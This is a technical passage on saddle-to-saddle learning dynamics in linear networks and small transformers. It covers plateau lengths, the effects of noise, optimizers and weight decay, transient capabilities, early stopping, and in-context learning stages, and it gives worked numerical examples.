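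Γ was also computed directly from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. After the constant was fixed from a single MNIST run, the predicted escape times for other targets, other starting scales and CIFAR-10 closely matched those in training. Escape times under full-batch gradient descent and minibatch training were also close to the predictions.

As it leaves the origin, the network also starts learning all of the target's features at once. With a single output, the correlation is one vector, so there is only one direction to grow along. A linear network with several outputs has a correlation matrix with several singular directions, each with its own growth rate. For perpendicular features with amplitudes 3, 1 and 0.5 and uncorrelated inputs, the single-output network's overlaps with the three features grow in the fixed ratio 3 : 1 : 0.5, whereas a linear network with modes of those strengths learns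 them one after another. Growth along the single direction can remove most of the loss. For tanh features of uncorrelated normal inputs, the best linear fit removes about 93% of it.

The remaining nonlinear part of the target may cause further plateaus. The theorem does not cover these, and Rawal and DeWeese leave open how long they last.

### Width, data and the starting weights

Zhang and colleagues varied the other influences one at a time in a two-layer linear network and in linear attention. The two models respond differently because the linear network separates directions by their strength in the data, while linear attention separates heads by their random starting size.

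The target had three singular values proportional to 1, 2^(−κ) and 3^(−κ), scaled to sum to 1. A linear network with whitened inputs learns a mode of strength s at rescaled time 1/s, so each solution lasts as follows.

| Exponent κ | Stay at the zero function | Stay at rank 1 | Stay at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

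The later plateaus shrink as the singular values move closer together. At κ = 0 they disappear, and the network jumps from the zero function to the full solution, as it did in the simulations. The first plateau remains, and by this formula it gets longer because the strongest mode is weaker. In linear attention, equal singular values shortened the plateaus but did not remove them, because the heads still started at different sizes.

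Adding heads shortened the plateaus in linear attention, while adding hidden units hardly changed those in the linear network. The effect in attention comes from the heads' largest random starting values. Among 10 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation α, the two largest are typically about 1.5α and 1.0α. Among 100 draws, they are about 2.5α and 2.15α. If each head follows the simple equation v′ = v², the time it takes to grow large is one over its starting value. The second head therefore grows large about 0.35/α after the first with 10 heads, but only about 0.07/α after it with 100.

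In a linear network, all hidden units contribute to each mode. Going from 10 units to 1,000 has about the same effect as multiplying the starting weights by 10, which shortens each wait by only 2.3/s. Jacot and colleagues saw plateaus grow longer with width because they made the starting weights smaller as the network got wider. A random w × w matrix with entries of size σ stretches vectors by about σ√w. If σ is 1/w, this stretch factor falls like 1/√w, and for a four-layer network the depth law makes the wait proportional to w. If σ is 1/√w, the stretch factor does not depend on width, which fits the constant plateaus they saw in that case.

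Linear networks that start with large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation skip the first plateau but still have later ones. At the first saddle they reach, the missing directions contain only the perturbation, so its size, not the size of the weights, replaces α in the distance.

Larger ordinary random initial weights shorten the plateaus, which shrink with ln(1/α), but each mode still takes about 2.2/s to rise from 10% to 90%. In the κ = 1 example, the second mode takes 8 units of time to rise, and the plateau before it lasts 25 units at α = 10⁻⁶, 13 at 0.001 and 4 at 0.1. At α = 0.1, the second mode starts rising before the first has finished, so training no longer shows distinct steps.

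### Noise near a saddle

Random noise can greatly shorten a wait. Suppose a component w grows at rate g and also receives random kicks of strength σ per square root of time. Within a time of about 1/g, the kicks add up to about σ/√(2g), after which exponential growth dominates. The wait is therefore at most about ln(√(2g)/σ)/g, however small the starting value. With g = 1 and σ = 0.001, this is about 7. Without noise, the wait is about 21 for a starting value of 10⁻⁹ and infinite for a starting value of exactly zero.

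This argument requires noise that persists at the saddle itself. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights provides this, but minibatch sampling does not. In the two-weight model, the gradient for u from a single example is −v·x·(y − uvx), which is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is likewise proportional to u. Both are zero for every example at u = v = 0, so no choice of minibatch can move the network away from the saddle.

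The same is true at later saddles, because the invariant manifolds of Zhang and colleagues exist for any training set, including a single minibatch. A minibatch step therefore cannot take a network off a manifold that it is exactly on. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) cite a matching result by Wang and Jacot, that the noise of stochastic gradient descent never raises the rank of a deep linear network. According to *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021), most theory on escaping saddles assumes either no noise or artificial noise, so its guarantees do not automatically apply to minibatch training.

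Near the saddle, minibatch noise makes the growth rate random. If the target is y = sx and each step uses one normally distributed x, then each step multiplies u = v = w by 1 + ηs·x², where η is the learning rate. Because these factors vary, their product typically grows more slowly than if every factor equaled the average. With ηs = 0.1, the typical growth is 9.2% per step instead of 10%, so the network stays near the saddle about 8% longer.

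Corlouer and colleagues observed this kind of delay in a six-layer linear network with five modes. Stochastic gradient descent learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent but took longer to learn each one. The researchers also solved a continuous model of the noise for aligned, balanced weights. The noise along a mode is largest while the network is learning that mode, and it vanishes afterwards if the labels are exact. In the two-weight model, the noise is proportional to a·(s − a), which is zero at both the saddle and the solution and largest halfway between them.

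Strong minibatch noise can trap a network near a saddle. If a small weight is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability at each step, its average grows by 5% per step. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so a typical weight shrinks toward the saddle. Corlouer and colleagues cite several studies in which noise of this type favours simpler subnetworks. At moderate learning rates, minibatch noise makes each stay slightly longer without changing their order, while at large ones it may prevent the network from leaving.

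### Step size, optimizers and weight decay

Gradient descent with learning rate η needs ln(1/α)/ln(1 + ηs) steps to learn a mode of strength s in a two-layer linear network. A larger η reduces the number of steps, but training becomes unstable near the solution once η exceeds 1/s₁, where s₁ is the greatest strength. For strengths 3, 1 and 0.5 and α = 0.001, the weakest mode takes about 1,400 steps at η = 0.01 and still takes about 45 at the limit of η = 1/3. For a given α, the ratio between the strongest and weakest modes therefore sets the minimum number of steps.

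Muon's equal-sized steps remove this floor. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) shows by calculation and simulation that, after a short alignment phase, full weight matrices behave like the single weights in the earlier Muon example. All their singular values grow by η per step, so a mode of strength s takes about √s/η steps to learn, and the network visits no intermediate saddles.

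Muon can get stuck in a different way, however. If u = 0.001, v = −0.001 and each step has size 0.002, both weights change sign at every step and stay near the origin. Rhee and colleagues avoid this by using smaller steps relative to the starting weights, or a much wider model. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, the relative escape times of the features determine whether they emerge in sequence or together.

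Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so its steps are also roughly constant. A four-weight chain that starts at 0.001 needs about a thousand Adam steps of size 0.001, while gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 needs five million. But Adam adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor. The gradient for each weight w in the chain is w³, so if the weights start at 10⁻⁵, the gradient is 10⁻¹⁵, far below that constant. The steps are then proportional to the gradient again, and the wait grows to about 50,000 steps.

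These figures are derived from the update rule. Measurements are scarcer, but the earlier comparison on a one-layer transformer, in which Adam shortened the plateau by up to almost a hundredfold, is consistent with them. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) notes that most theoretical work on simplicity bias analyses gradient descent, and the laws for dwell times also come from such analyses.

Weight decay has the opposite effect. In a two-layer network, a decay of λ reduces the growth rate of a mode of strength s near the saddle from s to s − λ. For modes of strength 3, 1 and 0.5 and α = 0.001, a decay of 0.4 increases the arrival times from 2.3, 6.9 and 13.8 to 2.7, 11.5 and 69. At λ = 0.6 the third mode never grows, and training ends at a rank-2 solution in which the other two modes have strengths 2.4 and 0.4 instead of 3 and 1.

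With three layers, any weight decay turns the origin into a local minimum, since dw/dt = s·w² − λ·w is negative whenever w is between 0 and λ/s. With s = 1, a weight that starts at 0.001 fails to escape for every λ above 0.001. This holds for gradient descent. Adam with weight decay usually applies the decay separately from the normalized step, and when the weight is small, the decay is negligible next to that step.

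### The share of training at each solution

In rescaled time, the dwell times don't depend on the initialization scale, so the fraction of training that a network spends at each solution approaches a limit set by the data. The next table gives these fractions for the two-layer network with strengths 3, 1 and 0.5, counting time until the last mode is half learned.

| α | Zero function | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
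|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 35% | 41% |
| 0.001 | 19% | 34% | 47% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 18% | 34% | 49% |
| Limit | 17% | 33% | 50% |

Martin and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations of networks with 500 inputs. As they reduced the initialization scale, the loss curves plotted against rescaled time approached a single curve.

For deeper linear networks with an aligned, equal start, the arrival times are also proportional to 1/s, so the limiting fractions are the same, though the waits are far longer. With random weights, the fractions in deep networks and in attention also depend on the draw, but shrinking all the weights of one draw by the same factor barely changes them.

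The initialization scale matters a great deal if training has a fixed length. A run of the two-layer network that stops at t = 10 has learned two modes if it started from α = 0.001 but only one if it started from α = 10⁻⁶. Rawal and DeWeese note more generally that the final model lacks whatever has not emerged when the compute runs out. People then use a solution that the network would have moved past with more training.

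### Smooth curves from many steps

Real data have many modes, and their steps can blur into a smooth loss curve. For example, when a two-layer linear network learns modes of strength 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on from initialization scale α = 0.001, successive modes arrive about 6 or 7 units of time apart, while the k-th mode takes 2.2k units to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength. From the third or fourth mode on, each rise therefore overlaps the next. The steps also get smaller, because learning the k-th mode lowers the loss by 1/(2k²). The loss remaining after k modes is about 1/(2k), so the curve looks like a gradual decline after the first few steps.

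A smaller initialization separates the steps only slightly better. At α = 10⁻⁶, the modes arrive about 13 units apart, and about six steps are distinct. In the high-dimensional limit that Martin and colleagues study, where the strengths fill a continuous range, no steps remain at any α.

The individual modes still switch on much as before. With α = 0.001, the tenth mode stays below 10% of its final strength until t ≈ 47 and passes 90% at t ≈ 69. Performance on a test that depends only on this mode would stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly, while the total loss declines smoothly.

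## When a visited solution counts as a transient capability

A network that leaves a saddle usually gives up nothing that anyone would miss. The two-weight model stops outputting zero, and a deep linear network adds a mode to those it already has. A transient capability is good performance on a stated test that a network reaches during training and later loses as training continues. A visited solution provides one only if four conditions hold:

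1. Someone fixed the test before looking at the training run.
2. The visited solution does well on the test, and clearly better than a trivial answer such as zero.
3. A solution that the network reaches later does worse on the same test.
4. The decline is real and does not come from the choice of metric.

If the test were not fixed in advance, every visited solution would count as a transient capability, because we could define the test as matching that solution's outputs exactly, and every later solution would do worse on it. The other conditions need more care, but the linear networks from earlier sections are simple enough that we can check them exactly.

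### The training loss only falls

Under gradient flow the weights obey dθ/dt = −∇L, so by the chain rule

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖².

The right side is never positive, so if the test is total training loss, each solution is at least as good as the one before and no capability can disappear. A decline can appear only on a different test. The candidates are new examples from the same source, a subset of the training examples or outputs, the target without its noise, and data from a different distribution.

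A capability can be lost in fewer ways if the network never sees an example twice. Overtraining, in which the error on new examples rises while the training error falls, comes from reusing a fixed set of examples, as Advani and Saxe (2017) point out in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*. When every example is fresh, small steps follow the gradient of the average loss over the whole source, so the error on new examples cannot rise. The error against the noiseless target cannot rise either, because it differs from the average loss only by a constant. The error can still rise on a subset of the source or on a different distribution.

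Real training, unlike gradient flow, sometimes raises the total training loss. If the curvature of the loss along a step is at most K, gradient descent with learning rate η lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηK/2)‖∇L‖², which guarantees a decrease only for η below 2/K. In the two-weight model, for example, the loss can oscillate instead of settling when η exceeds the stability limit of 1/s. Martin and colleagues cite studies that found such oscillations in factorized linear models.

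Minibatch noise can also raise the loss, especially near a saddle, where ‖∇L‖² and the guaranteed decrease are both tiny. For a model with one weight, inputs of mean square 1 and label noise of variance σ², the noise keeps the average loss about ησ²/4 above its minimum. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1 this is 0.0025, whereas learning a mode of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.125. Weight decay can raise the loss systematically, because the flow then lowers the sum of the loss and a penalty on the weights. A two-weight model that starts at a perfect fit to a slope of 1 drifts to 0.9 under a decay of 0.1, and its training loss rises from 0 to 0.005.

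These exceptions weaken the argument, but rerunning training with a smaller learning rate and larger batches can help identify why a capability disappeared. If the network lost it by moving to its next solution, it should disappear in the rerun too. If it survives, the step size or the noise probably caused the original decline. Testing for weight decay requires a separate rerun, because smaller steps do not remove its effect.

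### Nested solutions lose nothing

For the two-layer linear network with target strengths 3, 1 and 0.5, if the target is exact and the inputs are whitened, the error on new examples equals the training loss, so it falls at every step. Each solution the network visits contains the previous one, because a mode that has reached full strength stays there. On a test of any single mode, the error falls once and never rises.

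Nested solutions alone do not rule out a transient capability, though, because accuracy can still fall along such a path if the later modes are not part of the map that the test measures.

### When the later modes are noise

Suppose that the true map has a single mode of strength 3, and that noise in a finite training set adds ten spurious modes of strength 0.5, orthogonal to the true one and to each other. Gradient flow has no way to tell the two kinds apart, so the network learns all eleven. Let every mode start at a₀ = 10⁻⁶. Each then follows the logistic curve of the two-weight model. If a is the learned strength of the true mode and b that of each noise mode, the two errors are

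training loss = ½(3 − a)² + 5(0.5 − b)²,
error against the true map = ½(3 − a)² + 5b².

| Time | True mode | Each noise mode | Training loss | Error against the true map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.75 | 4.50 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.00 | 2.28 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.25 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.002 |
| 13 | 3.00 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 3.00 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
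| 20 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.25 |

The error against the true map reaches its minimum, about 3 × 10⁻⁸, at t ≈ 4.2. On this test, the visited one-mode solution is almost perfect, the zero function is bad, and the final solution is worse than the one-mode solution. These results hold for plain squared error, with no threshold, so the one-mode solution meets all four conditions.

How much the network loses depends on the amount of noise. The final error of 1.25 is well below the zero function's 4.5, so most of what the network learned remains useful. With 36 noise modes instead of ten, the final error would equal the zero function's, and with more it would be higher.

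A smaller start lengthens the good period. The next table shows when the error against the true map is below 0.1.

| Starting weights α | Starting product a₀ | Error below 0.1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻² | t = 1.2 to 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | t = 2.0 to 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | t = 2.8 to 12.2 | 9.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | t = 5.1 to 26.0 | 20.9 |

The network learns the true mode at a time of about ln(1/α)/3 and the noise modes at about ln(1/α)/0.5, so the interval between them grows like (5/3)·ln(1/α) as the initialization scale α shrinks. This growth indicates that the network visits a saddle.

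The network also never unlearns the true mode. At t = 20 it computes that mode at full strength, along with ten others. Taking the singular value decomposition of the final map and dropping every mode below strength 1 would recover the visited solution, so in this case the later modes mask the capability without erasing it.

### Overtraining without saddles

A network can reach its best test performance without visiting an intermediate solution. For example, a model with a single weight matrix has a convex loss with no saddles. When it is trained on the same data with whitened inputs, all of its modes approach their targets at the same rate, as s(1 − e^(−t)). Its error against the true map falls from 4.5 to 0.98 at t ≈ 1.5, then rises to 1.25. The lowest error is a compromise between learning the true mode and avoiding the noise, and starting closer to zero does not keep the model near it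 for longer.

Advani and Saxe analysed the single-layer case in detail, with one output, random inputs and noisy labels. The inputs have variance λ along a given direction of the training set, up to scaling. If the true weights have variance 1 and the noise has variance σ², that direction contributes

e^(−2λt) + (σ²/λ)·(1 − e^(−λt))²

to the average error on new examples. The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and the second is the noise it has fitted. For σ² = 0.2 and λ = 1, the contribution ends at 0.2, well below its starting value of 1. For λ = 0.1 it ends at 2, so in that direction complete training is worse than none.

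The contribution is smallest at t = ln(1 + λ/σ²)/λ, which is 1.8 for λ = 1 and 4.1 for λ = 0.1. The best stopping time therefore differs between directions, but stopping at the best overall time performed within 3% of the best possible quadratic penalty on the weights. Overtraining was worst when the number of examples equalled the number of weights, because very small values of λ are then common. With fewer examples than weights, some directions have λ = 0. The weights in those directions never change from their starting values, so stopping early helps much less if those values are large.

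Their deep linear network, which also has a single output, does have a plateau at the start. After the plateau, all directions grow under one shared speed factor, much as in the single-layer model. Such a network reaches its best test error on the way to the final solution rather than at an intermediate saddle. A rise in test error is therefore common, and attributing it to a saddle also requires evidence that the network visited one, such as a period of low test error that lengthens as α shrinks.

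### How strong the signal must be

The ten orthogonal noise modes make the arithmetic easy, but real noise has modes of many strengths and also tilts the true modes. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) analyzes this case for a student network learning from a noisy low-rank teacher. In its scaling, when the numbers of inputs and outputs are equal and large, the strengths of the noise modes fill the range from 0 to 2. A teacher mode of strength 1 or less can't be distinguished from them. A teacher mode of strength s > 1 appears in the training data with strength s + 1/s, and its directions agree only partly with the true ones. The product of the agreements on the input and output sides is 1 − 1/s².

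From these formulas one can compute the test error of a student that has learned only the strongest mode of its training data.

| Teacher strength | Strength in the training data | Agreement with the true directions | Test error (zero function = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 5.00 |

A visited solution with only the strongest mode breaks even with the zero function at a teacher strength of √3, about 1.73. Below that, it is worse than the zero function, even though the network learned the signal before the noise. A mode of strength 1.5 is also so close to the noise that, with a₀ = 10⁻⁶, the network learns the strongest noise mode about 0.3 units of time later, too soon for a plateau.

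For a teacher of strength 3, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the test error falls from 1 to about 0.26 and then climbs to about 11 as the student fits all the noise. Lampinen and Ganguli's solutions matched simulations of students with small starting weights. The best test error depended on the teacher and the noise rather than on the size of the student, as long as the student was large enough to fit the training data.

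The student learns the noisy mode at strength 3.33, but the error would be smallest at 2.67, the true strength times the agreement, so the visited solution is not the best possible one here. Lampinen and Ganguli likewise found a learning algorithm that provably outperforms gradient descent.

### The abandoned coordinate

In the two-input diagonal example of Pesme and Flammarion, the network drops its first coefficient of 0.2 and later brings it back as −0.2. Whether the coefficient of 0.2 was ever a capability depends on which of three tests we use.

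| Solution | Same data as in training | Second input is really zero | Second input is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| (0, 1.6) | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| (−0.2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

On the training data each solution improves on the one before, as it must.

The next test uses examples in which the second input is zero and the true output is −0.2 times the first input. On these examples, the coefficient of 0.2 has the wrong sign and gives a larger error than outputting zero, so the network corrects a mistake by dropping it.

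In the last test the target still depends on the second input, but the network receives a zero in its place, as if a sensor had failed. The first input is correlated with the missing one, and the best prediction from the first alone is 0.2 times its value. The visited solution (0.2, 0) makes this prediction. The final solution relies on the missing input and does worse than the zero function.

This last result only just fits the definition of a transient capability. The visited solution beats the zero function by 0.02, on a test whose change of distribution favours solutions that ignore the second input. The worsening from 0.12 to 0.20 would matter to someone who had planned for a faulty sensor before training, but it would show little if someone had searched for the test afterwards to make the first coefficient look valuable.

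Unlike in the noisy case, deleting part of the final solution cannot recover the earlier one, because the network has replaced the component that the earlier solution relied on. Removing the second coefficient from (−0.2, 2) leaves −0.2, whereas the earlier coefficient was 0.2.

### Errors that come and go

A transient capability is easy to confuse with the opposite pattern, in which a network does badly on something for a while and later gets it right. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies this opposite pattern as a model of how children acquire false beliefs that they cannot have learned from direct experience, such as that worms have bones.

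Their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One property belongs to all four, one to the animals, one to the plants, and each item has one of its own, such as flying for the canary. A property's value is 1 for an item that has it and 0 otherwise. With whitened inputs, the modes have strengths √7, √3, 1 and 1. The strongest describes what all the items share, the next separates animals from plants, and the last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

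At full strength, the modes contribute ¼, ¼, −½ and 0 to the answer to "can a salmon fly?". These add up to 0, the correct answer.

| Modes learned | Canary flies | Salmon flies | Oak flies | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All items | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 2.5 |
| Animals and plants | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| All four modes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the network can tell animals from plants but not one animal from another, it splits the canary's ability to fly evenly between the canary and the salmon. Its answer for the salmon gets worse twice, even though the total loss falls at every step. Saxe and colleagues call such an answer an illusory correlation. It can appear whenever different modes contribute to one property of one item with different signs. If two modes have close strengths s and s − Δ, the illusory correlation lasts for about Δ·ln(s/ε)/s², where ε is the starting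 strength, so it lasts longer from a smaller start. Saxe and colleagues proved that a network with a single weight matrix never shows the effect, because it approaches every answer steadily from one side.

At the start, the network's output for the salmon is correct because it outputs 0 for everything. If the test were this single question, the network would appear to have a capability at the start, lose it at the first step and regain it at the end. A visited solution therefore has to beat a trivial answer to count as a capability. A fair test would include both the canary and the salmon, and the first three solutions in the table fail it because they give the same answer for both animals.

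The example also shows how a metric can produce a decline. With the starting strength that Saxe and colleagues used, 10⁻⁴, the modes overlap in time and the answer for the salmon peaks at about 0.43, at t ≈ 3.4. If any answer above 0.4 counts as "yes", the network seems to pick up the false belief suddenly at t ≈ 3.0 and drop it at t ≈ 3.9. If the cut-off is 0.45, it never holds the belief, even though its weights and outputs are the same. A claim that a network gained or lost something abruptly should therefore rest on the underlying continuous quantity, or at least hold for several cut-offs.

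### When to stop training

Early stopping can keep a visited solution that later training would make worse. In two-layer linear networks, training time limits the rank of the solution. Martin and colleagues describe this as a sharp filter that keeps each mode of the data completely or not at all. Gradient descent on a single weight matrix instead fits all directions partially, some faster than others. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) also treats stopping time as a choice of rank.

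In the noisy example, stopping recovers the visited solution only if the true mode is clearly stronger than the noise, the starting weights are small enough to separate the two, and training ends within the window. For α = 0.001 the window runs from t = 2.8 to 12.2, so the exact stopping time within it hardly matters. If the true map also had a mode of strength 0.3, the network would learn it after the noise, at about t = 21, so no stopping time would give both true modes without the noise.

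The training loss does not show where the window is. Suppose that the ten modes of strength 0.5 belong to the true map after all. The weights' path depends only on the input-output correlations of the training set, which have not changed, so the training loss is the same throughout, including the plateau at 1.25. But stopping at t = 5 now leaves an error of 1.25 that further training would remove, whereas in the earlier version it was almost ideal. Martin and colleagues make the same point about generalization, which follows from the order of learning only if the strong directions are signal rather than sampling noise.

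Held-out examples can show whether a visited solution counts as a transient capability. *The power of small initialization in noisy low-tubal-rank tensor recovery* (2026) reconstructs a three-way array of numbers from noisy measurements. Gradient descent from small weights reached the same minimum error as the baseline method. Using a validation set to decide when to stop gave an error very close to that minimum, without knowledge of the target. Large random or spectral starting weights gave larger errors, which grew as the model's assumed rank rose above the true rank.

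Plateaus can cause early-stopping rules to end training too soon. A common rule stops when the validation error has not clearly improved for some time. In the noiseless network with strengths 3, 1 and 0.5 and a₀ = 10⁻⁶, the error only falls from about 0.63 to 0.60 between t = 3 and t = 5. A rule that waits two units of time would probably stop there, at the rank-1 solution, before the network learns the other two modes. The smaller the starting weights, the longer the rule has to wait. It is safer to train well past the expected plateaus, save the weights at regular intervals, and choose among the saved versions afterwards.

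For diagonal networks, the stopping rule of Declèves and colleagues uses the gradient instead of held-out examples. In their scaling, with 400 examples and noise of size 1, the slope of an irrelevant coordinate is typically about 0.05, and the largest among 10,000 such coordinates is about 0.2. A true coefficient of 1 has a slope of about 1 while it is missing from the solution, so it stands out. Setting the threshold requires an upper bound on how many true coordinates are missing or have the wrong sign and how many irrelevant ones the network inherited from pretraining, and the training set alone does not supply that bound.

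## Intermediate solutions in transformers that learn in context

A transformer learns in context when it works out a task from the examples in its input and applies the result to the next item, while its weights stay fixed. It acquires this ability through ordinary training on many sequences, each following a different rule. Some of the solutions that small transformers reach during this training are simple enough to identify, so we can ask whether they correspond to saddles and whether the network loses anything when it moves on.

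### Counting symbols, then pairs

A Markov chain generates a sequence in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of such sequences. Each sequence had 100 symbols, usually of two or three kinds, and came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the network had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself.

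It could do this in several ways. It could give every symbol the same probability, or it could count how often each symbol has occurred so far. The best strategy counts pairs. If the current symbol i has had N_i successors so far, c of them were symbol j, and there are k kinds of symbol, then the estimate for j is

(c + 1)/(N_i + k).

For example, with two symbols, eight earlier successors and six of them j, the estimate is 0.7.

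Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers and measured how far the predictions were from each strategy during training. The loss dropped quickly to the level of single-symbol counting, improved only slightly for a long time, and then dropped again to almost the best possible value. During the second drop, the predictions moved towards pair counting and away from single-symbol counting. Ten runs with different random seeds all followed this pattern, though the second drop came at different times. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, training had one more stage.

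The final network needs both layers. The first attends from each position to the symbol before it, and the second attends to the positions that follow an earlier copy of the current symbol. A one-layer transformer did no better than symbol counting, even with eight times as much training.

A calculation for a simplified model shows that, as in the two-weight model, the learning signal for one layer depends on the other layer. The first gradient step pushes the second layer towards matching identical symbols, but it pushes the first layer mostly towards the current position, which favours symbol counting. The first layer's gradient favours looking one position back only after the second layer has begun to match symbols.

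Stopping at symbol counting seems to slow learning. Edelman and colleagues also trained networks on chains in which both symbols are about equally frequent in the long run, so that counting single symbols is useless. These networks learned much faster, without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. In the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues, by contrast, the simple terms made the harder ones easier to find.

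### Why the gradient almost vanishes

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain such plateaus through the loss surface. They consider sequences in which the next symbol depends on the previous n − 1 symbols, and predictors that use only the last k − 1 of them. A predictor that counts single symbols has k = 1, and one that counts pairs has k = 2.

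These predictors have almost no gradient because their errors cancel. Suppose that after symbol A, the next symbol is B with probability 0.9 if C came before A and 0.1 if D did, with both cases equally common. A network that uses only A gives B a probability of 0.5, which is 0.4 too low in the first case and 0.4 too high in the second. Changing a weight helps only if it affects the two cases differently, and no single small change does if the network's sensitivity to every weight depends only on the symbols it already uses.

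Varre and colleagues constructed these predictors in a simplified two-layer transformer. Each first-layer head copies the symbol a fixed number of positions back, and the second layer compares the copied histories. They shortened the context by zeroing the value matrices of the heads that copy more distant symbols, along with the second-layer weights that read those heads' output. Each set of weights has zero gradient while the other is zero, as at the origin of the two-weight model.

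These points are described as near-stationary because the gradient vanishes only in a limit. One part of the bound comes from estimating probabilities from a sequence of finite length T, and the other is proportional to T√c·e^(−c), where c is the scale of the attention weights. For T = 32, this expression is about 0.5 at c = 5 and about 3 × 10⁻⁷ at c = 20. The limit therefore involves long sequences and large attention weights, whereas the limit in the saddle theorems for linear networks involves shrinking initial weights. The theorem also does not establish that the loss can be lowered near these points, which of them training visits, or how long it stays there. Varre and colleagues leave the dynamics to future work.

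Their experiment does match saddle-to-saddle dynamics. They trained the simplified transformer, with two heads in its first layer, on sequences of 32 symbols in which each symbol depended on the previous two. Both heads first spread their attention evenly, then both attended to the previous symbol during a long plateau, and finally one of them switched to the symbol two positions back. This differs from the linear attention of Zhang and colleagues, where the spare heads stayed near zero, but the theorem also allows several heads to perform the same function.

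These results make it plausible that saddles explain the Markov-chain stages. The network plateaus at a function that a transformer with fewer working parts could compute, and it can improve only through a coordinated change in its weights. But both groups used adaptive optimizers, and neither reports whether the plateaus get longer when the initial weights are smaller.

### What the network gives up

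Pair counting predicts better than symbol counting on the training distribution. Symbol counting does better on sequences whose symbols are independent of each other, because the previous symbol then carries no information and pair counting estimates each probability from only part of the sequence. The table gives the approximate average error of the ideal strategies for two symbols and sequences of length 100, measured as the divergence from the true probabilities in natural-log units.

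| Strategy | Random chains | Independent symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Counting symbols | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| Counting pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Testing on independent symbols is natural, because Edelman and colleagues included them among their test distributions. The error roughly doubles but stays far below that of the trivial answer, and the increase shrinks in proportion to 1/T as sequences get longer. Under the conditions for a transient capability, the decline is real but negligible.

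### Transient ridge

A larger loss occurs when the training tasks come from a limited set. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) gave a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights sequences of 16 examples (x, y). Each x is a random vector with 8 entries, and y = t·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125. The task vector t stays the same within a sequence, and the network has to infer it.

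They drew M tasks from a normal distribution before training and reused them throughout, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768. In one further run, every sequence had a new task. Two formulas describe what the network might learn. Both estimate the task from the examples so far and predict t̂·x for the next input. The specialized predictor takes a weighted average of the M known tasks,

t̂ = Σ_m w_m·t_m / Σ_m w_m,  w_m = exp(−Σ_j (y_j − t_m·x_j)²/(2σ²)),

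so a task that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight. This is the best possible predictor for the training data. Ridge regression makes no use of the known tasks:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X holds the earlier inputs and Y the earlier outputs. It is the best predictor when every task is new.

In one dimension, suppose the known tasks are 1 and −1 and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 0.5. The specialized predictor estimates 0.999, because task 1 fits the example much better than task −1. Ridge regression estimates 0.44. If the true task is 0.5, the ridge estimate is already close and will get closer with more examples, while the specialized predictor cannot converge to 0.5.

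Carroll and colleagues tested all the networks on new tasks throughout training. For M between 16 and 128, the error on new tasks first fell towards the level of ridge regression and then rose to that of the specialized predictor. Panwar and colleagues had already observed this pattern in 2024. The next table shows when the error on new tasks was lowest.

| Training tasks M | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Solution at the end (150,000 steps) |
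|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Specialized |
| 16 | 2,570 | Specialized |
| 64 | 9,200 | Specialized |
| 128 | 14,700 | Specialized |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |
| Unlimited | 150,000 | Ridge |

With a single training task, the network goes straight to the specialized solution and never does better on new tasks than at the start. With 362 tasks or more, it reaches ridge regression and stays there. Three smaller versions of the transformer behaved similarly.

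Carroll and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs on sequences from a task that all the networks had seen. They projected the outputs onto a few main directions of variation, and the networks' paths bent more towards ridge as M grew. Such projections can produce bends even from random motion, so the researchers relied on the paths' agreement with the error on new tasks.

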